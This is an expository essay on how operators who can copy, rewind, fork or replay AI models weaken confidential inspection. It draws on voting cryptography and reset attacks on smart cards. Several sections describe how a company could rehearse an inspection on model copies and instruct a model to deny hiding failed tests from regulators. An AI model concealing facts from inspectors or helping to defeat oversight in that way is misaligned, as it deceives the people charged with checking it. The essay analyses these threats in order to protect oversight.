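# Copying and rewinding AI models as a threat to private oversight

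## Private exchanges with an AI model and what copying allows

Private oversight of an AI model means questioning the model without letting its operator learn what was said. The operator is whoever runs the model and can copy it. This is usually the company that built it, but it could be a hosting firm, a thief, or someone who coerces the lawful owner. The overseer is the inspector, evaluator or other authority that wants to ask questions in confidence. A model is a computer program with some data attached, so its operator can save it, restore it and run as many copies as the hardware allows. Because the operator can duplicate the model being questioned, meeting in private protects the exchange less than it would protect a conversation between two people.

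Overseers want their exchanges with a model kept private partly because a model that has seen a test during training can score well on it without being any better at the underlying task. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell, head of policy at the data company Scale AI, says governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, learning the particular questions instead of the skill. Scale had built a set of 600 chemistry questions with a US government centre for AI standards, and Fenkell stressed that no model had seen them before. Keeping them unseen gets harder once testing starts, because in ordinary service the questions reach the operator's computers in readable form.

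The other reason for privacy is suspicion that the operator has instructed or trained the model to give inspectors reassuring answers. An inspector may want to ask the model about exactly that. *Uncoercible Communication* (Benaloh and Tuinstra, 1994) describes a human precedent, in which a hypothetical government auditor collects encrypted statements from employees of a nuclear power plant or a defence contractor. The auditor will learn little if supervisors can pressure the employees. Privacy removes only one source of false answers, the operator's ability to check whether the model followed its instructions. Private answers can still be false, and a model may be wrong about its own training.

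### The untappable channel

Cryptographers worked out what this kind of privacy requires by studying elections. A voter needs protection from eavesdroppers, but also from a vote buyer to whom she might choose to prove how she voted, or a violent relative who might force her to. Ali and Murray (2016), in *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, set out three requirements, each of which implies the one before. Ballot secrecy means the system does not reveal whom a voter chose. Receipt-freeness means the system also gives her no evidence that would prove her choice to someone else. Coercion resistance means she can vote as she likes even while appearing to cooperate with a coercer.

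Early electronic schemes gave each voter a receipt so that she could find her vote on a public board. In 1994 Benaloh and Tuinstra, and independently Niemi and Renvall, pointed out that the same receipt would satisfy a vote buyer. Encryption does not cure this, and a toy example from Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, makes it easy to see why. The election publishes three numbers: 23, 5 and 8. To vote for candidate 2, the voter's computer picks a random number, say 3, and posts two remainders after division by 23:

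- 5³ leaves 10
- 5² × 8³ leaves 12

With realistically large numbers, nobody can work out the vote from the posted pair without the election's secret key. But the voter can prove her vote to a buyer by revealing the random number that hid it, so that number works as a receipt. If she says it was 3, the buyer can repeat the calculation for candidate 2 and get the posted pair, 10 and 12. A vote for candidate 1 would have made the second remainder 7, so she cannot lie to the buyer about her vote.

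TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, has the same weakness. McMurtry, Boyen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Remote Voting with Paper Assurance*, note that TLS users can prove what they sent by exposing the key that encrypted the session. TLS therefore can't keep an exchange secret if either party wants to reveal it or is forced to.

Voting researchers therefore assume something stronger, an untappable channel, whose content no third party can observe and whose users cannot later prove what passed over it. *Laocoön* (Zhang and Xiong, 2019) describes it as a replacement for the physical voting booth. A booth amounts to an untappable channel in both directions, but some protocols need only one direction. For instance, the election authority can mix its own randomness into the ballot before posting it. The voter never learns that randomness, so she cannot reproduce the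 posted ballot for a vote buyer.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is necessary. McMurtry and colleagues state that a single one-way untappable channel is necessary and sufficient for receipt-freeness. Zhang and Xiong consider such a channel impractical over the Internet and offer a protocol that needs only an anonymous channel, in which an observer cannot tell who sent what. For someone inspecting an AI model, anonymity seems a poor substitute for an untappable channel, because the operator already knows which model is answering.

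Benaloh and Tuinstra's own protocol shows what the sender has to be able to do. The auditor (the recipient) first sends the employee (the sender) a random key over a one-way private channel. The key has L + N bits, where L is the length of the message. The employee combines the message with the first L bits, publishes the result, and attaches the last N bits unchanged as a tag. A coercer might give the employee a fixed rule f that turns whatever key arrives into a transmission, and demand to see the key afterwards. The employee then invents a second key, K′, publishes f(K′), and gives the coercer K′. The coercer applies f to K′ and finds that the result matches the published transmission. The auditor, who knows the real key, sees that the tag is wrong and treats the message as coerced. The auditor fails to detect a coerced message with probability 2⁻ᴺ, about one in a million for a tag of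 20 bits.

All this depends on the coercer not watching while the sender composes the message, a premise Benaloh and Tuinstra call critical. They think this is reasonable for people, who have voting booths and could have secure rooms. But a model composes its messages inside a machine that normally belongs to the operator.

Coercion resistance requires still more, because a coercer can do harm without ever learning a vote. He can keep the voter from voting, take over her credentials, or make her vote at random, three examples that Ali and Murray credit to Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005). In *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols*, Küsters and Truderung (2009) define coercion resistance by two conditions. For every set of instructions v that a coercer might give, the voter must have a counter-strategy v′ that achieves her own goal, and the coercer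 must be unable to tell, from everything he can see, whether she followed v or v′.

Even this definition needs an exception, because if the coercer demands a vote for a candidate who then receives no votes, he knows that the voter disobeyed, and no protocol can prevent that. Keeler and Smyth report a survey of four other prominent formal definitions that found three unsuitable.

In an inspection, v corresponds to whatever the operator has told the model to say. The inspector wants the model to be able to say something else without the operator finding out.

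### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the learned numbers that define it, and they normally stay fixed while people use it. The context is the text of the current exchange and the intermediate results the program has computed from it. At each step, the program uses the weights and context to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls this selection "sampling". The same question can produce different answers because of it.

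The randomness in that choice is usually artificial. A program computes a long series of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats sampling as a function of a list of probabilities and a seed. One common method lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. If "yes" has probability 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "perhaps" 0.1, then "no" covers the stretch from 0.6 to 0.9. If the seed produces the number 0.72, the model's next token is "no". Anyone with the same probabilities and the same seed will also get "no".

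In practice the probabilities vary slightly from run to run. Thinking Machines point out that commercial services do not give repeatable answers even at temperature 0, the setting at which the program always takes the most likely token. But an operator who wants repeatable answers can get them. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system built for this purpose and reports its developers' own tests. On two separate machines with the same type of graphics processor (GPU), the outputs and underlying scores matched to the last bit over 10,000 runs, using a benchmark of 1,000 prompts. Between two different types of GPU, the scores differed by about one part in ten million. A difference that small changes a token only when the random number falls almost exactly on a boundary, but this can happen over a long text, and everything after the changed token may then differ too.

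### What makes up the state

A model's state is everything, apart from new input, that determines what it does next. It includes more than the weights, and its parts are stored in different places.

| Part of the state | What it contains | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers, identical for every conversation | Disk, and GPU memory while the model runs |
| Context | The tokens so far, including any hidden instructions from the operator | Server memory, often also the operator's logs |
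| Key-value cache | Intermediate results computed from the context | GPU memory, sometimes slower storage |
| Stored memory | Notes and files that carry over between conversations | A database or disk, often on another machine |
| Keys | Secrets for decrypting and signing messages | Memory or disk, or protected hardware |
| Random-generator state | The seed and the current position in its series | Memory of the program that runs the model |

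The key-value cache saves time by storing intermediate results, so that a later request with the same opening doesn't have to repeat the work. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the service saves these results and not the tokens themselves. The saved results can outlast the exchange. According to Microsoft's *prompt caching* page, the ordinary cache empties within an hour of its last use, while an extended version moves the data to storage beside the GPU and keeps it for up to 24 hours. A technical note titled *kv cache* lists other places the cache can be stored, including the server's main memory and remote storage. A promise to delete a conversation therefore has to cover the saved results as well as the transcript.

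The cache is also the easiest part for an operator to do without, since the operator can recompute it from the weights and the tokens. For a simple chat system with no stored memory, the weights, a text log and the seed are therefore enough to make a usable copy of the model in mid-conversation.

### Rerun, rewind, fork and replay

Rerunning a model means running a copy of it on chosen or recorded input. An operator who has logged a customer's question and the random seed can later feed both to a copy and watch it produce the same answer.

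Rewinding a model means returning it to an earlier saved state, so that it keeps no trace of what happened afterward. Suppose a model playing a guessing game guesses "seven" and is told that this is wrong. If the operator then restores the state saved just before the guess, the model has no record of the guess or the reply. Engineers also call this rollback or reset.

Forking a model means running two or more copies from the same state on different inputs. In a negotiation over a used car, for example, the operator can give one copy of the buyer's model an asking price of 9,000 dollars and another copy a price of 8,000, then compare the replies. An operator with a single machine can get the same result more slowly by rewinding the model between the two offers.

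Replay means feeding a recorded message into the system again as if it were new, which requires no copy of the model. If a manager's signed instruction to pay an invoice arrives on Monday and someone resends it on Friday, a system that doesn't check for repeats pays twice. The signature is genuine both times, but the second message lacks freshness, which means it is an old message presented again and not the latest one.

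Replay works to some extent on a human witness, since someone can show her an old letter and call it new. The other three operations have no human counterpart. A witness whom a lawyer questions twice remembers the first session, and may notice what the lawyer is after, grow more careful or complain to the judge. Nobody can interview her in two rooms at once from the same starting point. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking AI outputs that relies on this difference. The checker repeatedly restores the model to the same state and asks a new question each time, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The guarantee fails if the model has access to external storage that the checker does not also rewind, because the model could use it to keep a record of earlier questions, much as a witness remembers them.

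In their setting, the checker controls the machine and benefits from rewinding it, but in private oversight the operator usually has that control, so the ability to rewind works against the checker.

### Operators who can read and operators who can only restart

Some operators can read the whole state because they have the weights in usable form and can see the context. They can load both onto any suitable computer, perform all four operations, and ask every copy their own questions. A company that runs its own model on its own servers is normally in this position.

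Other operators house a sealed machine. They control its power supply, disk and network cable, but cannot see inside. The usual way to build one is with an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a scheme in which the GPU carries a signing key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. The machine receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model, only after a remote service has checked a signed report on the hardware and software. This check is known as attestation, and NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event at startup.

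An operator who cannot read a sealed machine may still be able to restart it. He can cut the power, restore last week's encrypted disk without being able to decrypt it, start a second machine from the same disk, or resend old messages. Suppose the sealed machine answers questions from anyone, keeps count on that disk, and shuts down permanently after the third answer. The operator can restore the disk after every third question and get as many answers as he likes without breaking the seal. Restarting gains him much less if the machine accepts questions only from the overseer and encrypts every reply to her, because he can make it repeat its replies but cannot read them. Many real installations are only partly sealed. For example, a model may run inside an enclave but keep its notes in an ordinary database, where the operator can read them unless the enclave encrypts them before they leave.

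## An inspector's interview with a hosted model

Outsiders who test a commercial AI model commonly reach it through an interface on the company's own servers. The company could in principle watch everything they do there, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). Some companies promise certain customers not to keep records, but Bucknall and colleagues find it unclear whether those promises cover evaluations or could be verified. They know of no cryptographic method for proving that a company isn't logging. For similar reasons, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

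A company can have honest reasons to watch the testers, such as checking that they keep to the agreed rules. But Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger of letting it watch to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised an official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI company wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and still controls the system.

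The following interview is invented, and the reasoning about it is original unless a source is named. A company runs a model that helps its engineers write safety reports. An inspector from a regulator asks the model, "Has anyone told you to leave failed tests out of your reports?" The company may have put such an instruction in the hidden text that precedes every conversation, or trained the model to behave that way. The company's managers know whether they did this, and they want to find out whether the model admitted it.

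### The reply as a calculation

The model's reply depends on four things:

y = f(W, s, x, r)

Here y is the reply, f is the program that runs the model, W is the weights, x is the inspector's message, and r is the random numbers the program uses to pick tokens. The rest of the model's state is s, which includes the hidden instructions, the conversation so far, any stored notes and the model's keys. In a longer interview, the formula applies to each reply in turn.

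Researchers who verify hosted models describe them in much the same way. *IMMACULATE* (2026) presents a way to prove that a server ran the model it advertised, with a proof that covers the model, seed, prompt and response. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) adds that a model given the original prompt and the first part of its own reply, under the same conditions, produces exactly the rest. An operator with the first half of a transcript could therefore regenerate the remainder.

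Suppose the model begins its reply with "Yes" with probability 0.97 and "No" with probability 0.03. Suppose the company built the model, wrote the hidden instructions and agreed to hold the interview on a sealed machine. The company knows W and s because it supplied them, but whether it also knows x and r depends on the seal. For instance, the inspector's message might arrive encrypted, with the key inside the sealed machine, and the machine might take its random numbers from a physical source on the chip.

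| What the company lacks | What it can work out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The exact reply | Nothing |
| r | The probability of each possible reply to the inspector's question | Which reply the model gave |
| x | The exact reply to any question the company tries | Which question the inspector asked, and so which reply she got |
| x and r | The probability of each reply to any question the company tries | The question and the reply |

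A company that holds all four can delete the reply in front of witnesses and compute it again later. A promise to delete answers therefore gives very little protection if the company keeps the questions and the seeds.

If the company is missing only r, it knows what the inspector asked and that "Yes" had a probability of 0.97, but it can't rule out that she got one of the rare denials. This uncertainty protects her only to the extent that the probabilities are evenly spread, and here they are very uneven.

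A company that knows r but not x can compute the model's exact answer to any question it thinks of, but it doesn't know which of those answers the inspector received. Even if it later learned that the model had said "Yes", it wouldn't know what question the inspector had asked.

If the company has neither x nor r, it can only list likely questions and estimate how the model tends to answer each. In an interview about a single well-known suspicion, this may work nearly as well as what the company can do in the other cases, because it can guess what the inspector will ask and the model's answer hardly varies.

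### Why the model and the inspector cannot share a secret

The inspector might try to keep the interview private from the company by agreeing on a secret key with the model. This fails if the company can read the model's complete state and all the traffic.

The company can compute any key that the inspector shares with the model. To prove this, let M be everything the model's machine held when the interview began, and let T be everything that reached the machine afterwards, both the inspector's messages and any random numbers from outside. M and T determine the machine's later contents, so any key K that the model can compute is the output of some program g run on M and T. The company has M, T and g, so it can run g too and get K. Stronger encryption would not help, because the company gets the key by repeating the model's steps on the same numbers, with the same amount of computation, and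 doesn't need to break a code.

The Diffie–Hellman exchange, the standard way for two strangers to agree on a key in public, shows what happens. Both sides use the public numbers 5 and 23.

- The inspector secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷ after division by 23, which is 17.
- The model secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10.
- The inspector computes 10⁷ and the model computes 17³. Both leave the remainder 14, which becomes their key.

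When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, someone who sees only the two messages cannot in practice find the key. But the company reads the 3 from the model's memory, takes the inspector's 17 from the network, and computes 17³ itself.

Information theory gives the same result. Suppose Alice and Bob want to produce a secret key, where Alice holds data X, Bob holds related data Y and an eavesdropper holds Z. According to *Linking Classical and Quantum Key Agreement*, the rate at which they can do so never exceeds I(X;Y|Z), the information X and Y have in common beyond what Z already provides. If Alice is the inspector, Bob is the model and the eavesdropper is the company, Z contains all of Y, so I(X;Y|Z) is zero. The rate can't be negative, so it must also be zero, even though *New Properties of Intrinsic Information and Their Relation to Bound Secrecy* (2023) notes that nobody has found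 a simple formula for the exact rate in general.

The argument depends on the word "complete". If the company copies the model's state at noon and the model draws its secret 3 from a physical random source at one o'clock, the noon copy doesn't contain the 3. To learn the number, the company would have to be reading the machine at one o'clock or find the number still in memory later.

Partial access can still be enough to do damage. *Stronger Security of Authenticated Key Exchange* (LaMacchia, Lauter and Mityagin, 2006) examines SIG-DH, a key-exchange protocol in which the parties sign their messages. It shows that an otherwise secure version can become vulnerable if an attacker learns the random bits used in a signature and the signature scheme can't withstand that leak. An operator who can see only r may therefore be able to defeat protection that seems to depend on the keys in s.

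Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, can keep the inspector's question private on the company's machines. She would encrypt the question with a key that never leaves her own computer. The company would run the model on the encrypted question and send back an encrypted reply for her to decrypt. The company could still compute everything that the machine running the model can, but neither could read the question, so only the inspector would know it. Such calculations are much slower than ordinary ones, and the company could still run the model unencrypted and ask it questions of its own.

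The inspector can also hide what she is investigating. She could ask twenty questions, on matters from overtime to failed tests, when she cares about only one. A company that read every answer would not know which one she came for, but it would still see what the model said about the failed tests. All of this assumes that her own side is secure, but *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists coercion and bribery among the threats to people who oversee AI.

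### What the weights leave out

The model's weights don't change during the interview, so the file is the same whatever the inspector asks. A thief who takes only the weights therefore learns nothing about x, no matter how many copies they make. The company could put information about x into the weights by training the model on its logs, but it would learn nothing new because it already has the logs.

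A copy of the model's state s made before the interview doesn't contain the inspector's question x. To learn the real question, the company needs a trace of it, such as a log, a later copy of the state, or an observation from outside the sealed machine.

Even a faint trace can be useful if the company can test guesses against it. Suppose the company does not know x but knows W, s and r, and can see the length of the encrypted reply. (Encryption usually hides a message's contents but does much less to hide its length.) The company writes down 1,000 questions that an inspector might ask. It runs a copy of the model on each, with the same r, and compares the length of each reply with the length it observed.

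Assume that the inspector's question is on the list and that the reply lengths spread evenly over 200 values. Her question is certain to match. Each of the other 999 has a 1 in 200 chance of matching by accident, so about five of them will. The expected number of candidates is

1 + 999/200 ≈ 6

The company has narrowed 1,000 possible questions to about six without decrypting anything. It can probably narrow them further because it can also see the length of the question. If the questions on the list are spread evenly over 50 lengths, independently of the reply lengths, the expected number left falls to 1 + 999/(50 × 200), or about 1.1, so usually only the real question would remain.

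These figures overstate how much the company can learn from the length of a reply. Real replies are often similar in length, and length is nearly useless if the inspector insists on a plain "yes" or "no". The sealed machine can also pad its messages. If it pads every reply to one of four sizes, and the replies divide evenly among them, about 251 of the 1,000 questions remain possible. If it pads them all to the same size, their length rules out no questions.

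A company that obtains the whole reply can test its guesses about the question much more precisely. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a test to catch providers that run a cheaper model than they advertised or make errors in running it. The checker takes the provider's reply and the seed, and compares each token with the one a trusted copy would have picked. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match. The company could run the same comparison for each question on a list of possible questions. With the wrong question, fewer tokens should match, and the difference would add up over a long reply. A reply of only "Yes" would still fit hundreds of questions. The test also takes fairly little compute, because the copy processes the finished reply in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

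Guessing the question is harder without r, because the same question can then produce replies of many different lengths. A given length makes some questions more likely but rules out few.

The inspector can create much the same situation herself by adding thirty random words to her question and telling the model to ignore them. The company's list would then have to include every possible set of thirty words. If the extra words change the length of the reply at all, each question on the original list will match the observed length with some sets of words and not with others. The trick helps less with short answers, which may be the same whatever the thirty words are.

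### Asking the copies instead

All of this concerns the words that actually passed between the inspector and the model. The company might not need them, because it can put the question to a copy of the model and see what the copy says. This hypothetical questioning requires neither x nor r.

Suppose the company starts 100 copies from the model's state before the interview. It tells each one that an inspector is asking about failed tests, and 97 of them say "Yes". The company can now predict what the model told the real inspector, or what it will tell her next week, without a transcript, and it will usually be right. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of "Yes" answers is roughly 92% to 99%.

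The company has recovered nothing from the interview, and it would have got the same result if the inspector had cancelled. The 97 copies are evidence of what the model tends to say, not of what it said on Tuesday. That distinction would matter in court, but it matters little to a company that wants to know whether its secret is safe.

Hypothetical questioning also lets the company prepare. If 97 copies admit to the instruction, the company can add a line telling the model to deny it, then test that line on another 100 copies. It can keep revising the line and testing it on new copies until nearly all of them deny the instruction, and only then let the inspector in. The company therefore has a good idea of whether the model will obey before the interview begins. A human coercer has only one voter and one election, and a coercion-resistant voting system keeps him from finding out whether she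 obeyed.

AI developers already question models this way for legitimate reasons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an auditing tool called Petri, in which one AI model, the auditor, questions another and can roll the conversation back to try something else. In one sample scenario in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who tries to get the other model to support his destructive plans. The instructions encourage the auditor to roll back freely whenever the model refuses or seems unenthusiastic. Anthropic used audits of this kind in its published safety assessments, and the UK's AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that wanted to rehearse an inspector's visit would need little more than the same tool and a different scenario.

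The company doesn't need copies for one-word answers, because the program calculates the probability of "Yes" before it picks a token. Bucknall and colleagues recommend giving evaluators such probabilities, which the company already has, because they save running the same question repeatedly. The company needs copies mainly for longer replies, or for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because in those cases no single number in the program gives the probability of a confession.

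Rare answers take more runs to find. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) examines this problem for memorised text. To estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from *The Great Gatsby* almost word for word, one can run the same prompt many times and count the matches. Reliably estimating a small probability this way takes orders of magnitude more computation than seeing the passage appear once.

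The same would be true of a model that admits to the instruction only once in 10,000 interviews. The company would need to interview about 30,000 copies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one admission, and about a million to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. That difficulty does little to help the inspector, who will almost certainly not hear the admission either.

Could anything stop the company from asking? Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *One-Time Programs*, studied programs that a user can run only once, on an input of his choice, and that should reveal nothing beyond the result. They observed that software alone can't achieve this, because anyone can copy it and run it again. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeats that one-time programs on non-quantum computers need trusted hardware.

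Goldwasser and colleagues propose a small, very simple memory device that holds two keys and a marker that nobody can reset. When the user asks for one key, the device sets the marker and releases that key. It then releases no more keys, so the other one is lost for good. Enough of these devices, combined with ordinary software scrambled in the right way, make a program that runs only once, because each run uses up keys that the user can't get back.

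In principle, someone could turn a language model into such a program and give it to a hosting firm, though this may not be practical for a program as large as a language model. The firm could then host one interview and would have nothing left to question afterwards. This would not restrain the company in the example, because it built the model and can make as many ordinary copies of the original as it wants.

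### Answering at random

Survey researchers have long used a method called randomised response to get honest answers to embarrassing questions. Each person answers partly at random, for example by secretly rolling a die and lying if it lands on certain numbers. Nobody can hold a particular "Yes" against her, because the roll may have produced it. A model could try the same method.

Suppose the model tells the truth with probability 3/4 and otherwise says the opposite, using fresh random numbers that the operator, a hosting firm, can't see. The firm doesn't know whether the developer trained the model to hide failed tests, but it learns that the model answered "Yes". The chance of that answer was 3/4 if the model was trained to hide them and 1/4 if it wasn't, so the reply favours the suspicion by 3 to 1. If the firm had thought the two possibilities equally likely, it is now 75% sure, which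 leaves the model some room for denial.

Now the firm asks 1,000 copies, each with its own random numbers. If the model was trained to hide failed tests, about 750 will say "Yes". The standard error, which measures how far such a share typically strays by chance, is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0137

The observed share is 0.25 above one half, or about 18 standard errors, which is too far to be plausibly due to chance. If the model had been innocent, the share would have been near 250 in 1,000.

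Twenty copies would probably have been enough. If 15 answer "Yes" and 5 answer "No", each "Yes" multiplies the odds by 3 and each "No" divides them by 3, so the odds end up at 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1.

Randomised response works in surveys because the researcher gets one answer from each person and can't rewind her to before she rolled the die. With a model, the method hinders the inspector more than the firm it is meant to guard against. The inspector gets one reply and so has odds of only 3 to 1 on the true answer, while the firm can question copies of the model until it is practically certain.

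Making the answers more random doesn't fix this. If the model told the truth 51% of the time, the firm would have to run about 62,500 copies to get a gap of five standard errors. But the inspector would learn almost nothing from her single reply, since the odds that it was true would be 51 to 49. She could ask the same question thousands of times, but she would then learn what the firm can learn without her.

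The fresh random numbers do protect the particular outcome. After running its 1,000 copies, the firm knows that the model answers "Yes" three times in four, but not whether the inspector got a "Yes" or a "No". That would matter if the outcome were itself the secret, as it is with an encryption key. A thousand copies with separate random sources would draw a thousand different keys, none of which would help the firm guess the original's. But the inspector wants an honest answer to a question of fact to depend on the truth as reliably as possible, and the more reliably it does, the better the copies predict it.

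The inspector could instead supply the randomness herself. She flips a coin, puts the result in her encrypted message, and asks the model to reverse its answer if the coin came up heads. An operator that sees the reply but not the message learns nothing from it, since "Yes" and "No" are equally likely whatever the truth is. The inspector knows how the coin fell, so, unlike with the die, she loses no information. However, the operator can still ask a copy of the model the same question without the coin flip.

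### When the copies give the wrong answer

The prediction depends on the copies having the same W and s as the original and on the company asking them something close to the real question, and either condition can fail.

A thief might have the weights without the hidden instructions. If the order to leave out failed tests was in those instructions, the thief's copies never received it and may truthfully deny receiving it. They would reveal the order only if the company had trained it into the weights.

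The original may also have received new information after the company copied it. Suppose the company makes its copy at 9 a.m., and at 11 a.m. an engineer tells the running model to drop two failed brake tests from a report. At noon the inspector asks her question. The copies have no record of the brake tests, so 97 out of 100 might answer "No" while the original answers "Yes". Running 10,000 copies would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer, because they all lack the same information. The company has used the 9 a.m. value of s to predict a reply that depends on its value at noon.

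A company with good logs can close this gap quickly. The engineer's message passed through its servers, so the company can add it to the copies' context and ask again. The gap stays open if the fact reached the model by a route the company doesn't record, or if the people running the copies don't know what to look for. It may also stay open if the model keeps notes on a machine outside the company's control.

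The inspector can also bring new facts. She might paste an internal memo from a former employee into her encrypted message and ask the model whether the memo matches what it has seen. The model might answer quite differently after reading the memo. The company doesn't know she has the memo, so it wouldn't think to show it to the copies.

The copies may also respond differently to a rehearsal than to a real inspector, which is a problem for anyone who tests a model with staged interviews. Answers can also depend on wording, and although the company can try many wordings, it can only try those it thinks of. For example, a model that denies being "told to hide" failed tests might readily agree that it was instructed to "focus on successful results".

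## A smart card reset to its starting state

Cryptographers first studied rewinding on smart cards, which are much simpler than language models. These cards often have no built-in power supply and no rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power. Anyone can therefore reset such a card by disconnecting and reconnecting the power, as Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues explain in *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*. The card returns to its starting state and, if it carries a fixed supply of random numbers, reuses them.

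In 2000 Canetti, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali asked which cryptographic protocols stay secure against an attacker who can reset a smart card to its starting state. This attacker has much the same powers as an operator who houses a sealed AI model. Neither can see inside the device, but both can restart it as often as they like and choose what to send it.

### How a card proves that it holds a secret

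If a card identified itself by sending its secret to the card reader, a dishonest reader could then impersonate the card. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by convincing the reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers test whether a proof meets this standard by asking if the reader could have produced the whole conversation without the card. If so, the reader can't have gained any useful information from the conversation.

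Schnorr identification is a well-known protocol of this type. It uses the same remainder arithmetic as the Diffie–Hellman exchange, here with p = 23 and g = 2. When powers of 2 are divided by 23, the remainders repeat every q = 11 steps, so adding a multiple of 11 to an exponent doesn't change the result. The card's secret is 7, and its public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23.

1. The card picks a random number, 3, and sends the remainder of 2³, which is 8.
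2. The reader sends a random challenge, 2.
3. The card multiplies the challenge by its secret, adds its random number, and sends the remainder after division by 11. Here 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, so it sends 6.

The reader checks that 2⁶ and 8 × 13² leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 18, so the reader accepts. With numbers of realistic size, nobody could do the equivalent of working back from 8 to 3 or from 13 to 7. The reply of 6 doesn't reveal the secret because the unknown random number masks it.

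A reader picking challenges at random could have made up such a conversation by choosing the challenge 3 and the reply 4 first, then calculating that the opening number must be 9. The check works because 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ both leave a remainder of 16. An impostor can't use this trick on a live reader, because he has to send the opening number before he learns the challenge.

### Two replies from one random number

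Suppose an attacker has the card and acts as the reader. He completes one run, resets the card, and runs it again with a different challenge.

| | First run | After the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Card's opening number | 8 | 8 |
| Attacker's challenge | 2 | 5 |
| Card's reply | 6 | 5 |

The opening number is the same because the card used the same random number r. If x is the secret, the attacker has two equations, counting in remainders after division by 11:

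6 = r + 2x

5 = r + 5x

Subtracting one from the other removes r:

x = (6 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 1/(−3)

In this arithmetic, −3 is the same as 8. Since 8 × 7 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 7, so x = 7. The attacker has learned the secret without opening the card, and the calculation is just as easy with numbers hundreds of digits long.

*Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks*, by Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, describes the same attack on an older protocol. In that protocol, the card answers one challenge with a random number and the other with that number multiplied by the secret, so an attacker who gets both answers can find the secret by division. The paper also shows that every identification protocol built on a proof of knowledge fails in this way.

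The reason is that cryptographers say a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called an extractor, can recover the secret by running the machine, resetting it and trying other challenges. The subtraction above is the extractor for Schnorr's protocol. It was meant for mathematical proofs, but someone who can reset a real card can run it on the card. According to Bellare and colleagues, this broke most of the efficient smart-card schemes in the literature.

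### Proofs that survive resetting

Canetti and his co-authors also reported a positive result. Proving that a statement is true is different from proving that you have the evidence for it. For example, someone could prove that a sudoku has a solution without proving that they have found it.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) recount in *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* that Canetti's group constructed zero-knowledge proofs of the first kind that survive resetting. These cover every statement in the class NP, meaning every statement with a short written proof that a computer could check quickly. The construction takes many rounds of messages and assumes a secure commitment scheme, which lets a sender fix a hidden value now and reveal it later. The group also found a version with a fixed number of rounds, but it required the verifier (the party who checks the proof)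 to publish a key beforehand and rested on a stronger assumption.

The group showed that, under the standard definition, no proof of knowledge can survive a reset, except for statements so easy that the verifier could decide them alone. The Schnorr card can't avoid this limit by proving only that its statement is true, because everyone already knows that some exponent produces the public key 13. The card has to show that it holds that exponent.

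Resetting also lets an attacker hold several conversations at once with a single card, as Goyal and Sahai explain in *Resettably Secure Computation*. The attacker breaks off one conversation, resets the card, and starts another. To return to the first, he resets the card again and repeats his earlier messages, which brings the card back to where he stopped. He can therefore choose what to say in one conversation after seeing the replies in another, which gives him the benefits of forking with only one machine.

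### Random numbers computed from the messages

The card is vulnerable because it uses the same random number with two different challenges. Canetti's group removed this weakness by giving the card a second secret, the key to a pseudorandom function. The outputs of such a function look random to anyone without the key, but the same input always gives the same output. The card computes its random number from the key and the messages it has received, instead of drawing it from a fixed supply.

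If the attacker resets the card and sends the same messages, he gets the same replies and learns nothing new. If he sends different messages, the card computes an unrelated random number. The card needs neither fresh randomness nor any memory of earlier runs.

In Schnorr's protocol, though, the card has to send its opening number before it receives a challenge. Bellare and colleagues, who credit the technique to Canetti's group, therefore have the reader speak first:

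1. The reader commits to a challenge, in effect sending it in a sealed envelope.
2. The card computes its random number from its key and the sealed envelope, and sends the opening number.
3. The reader opens the envelope.
4. The card checks that the challenge is the one the reader sealed. If so, it replies as before.

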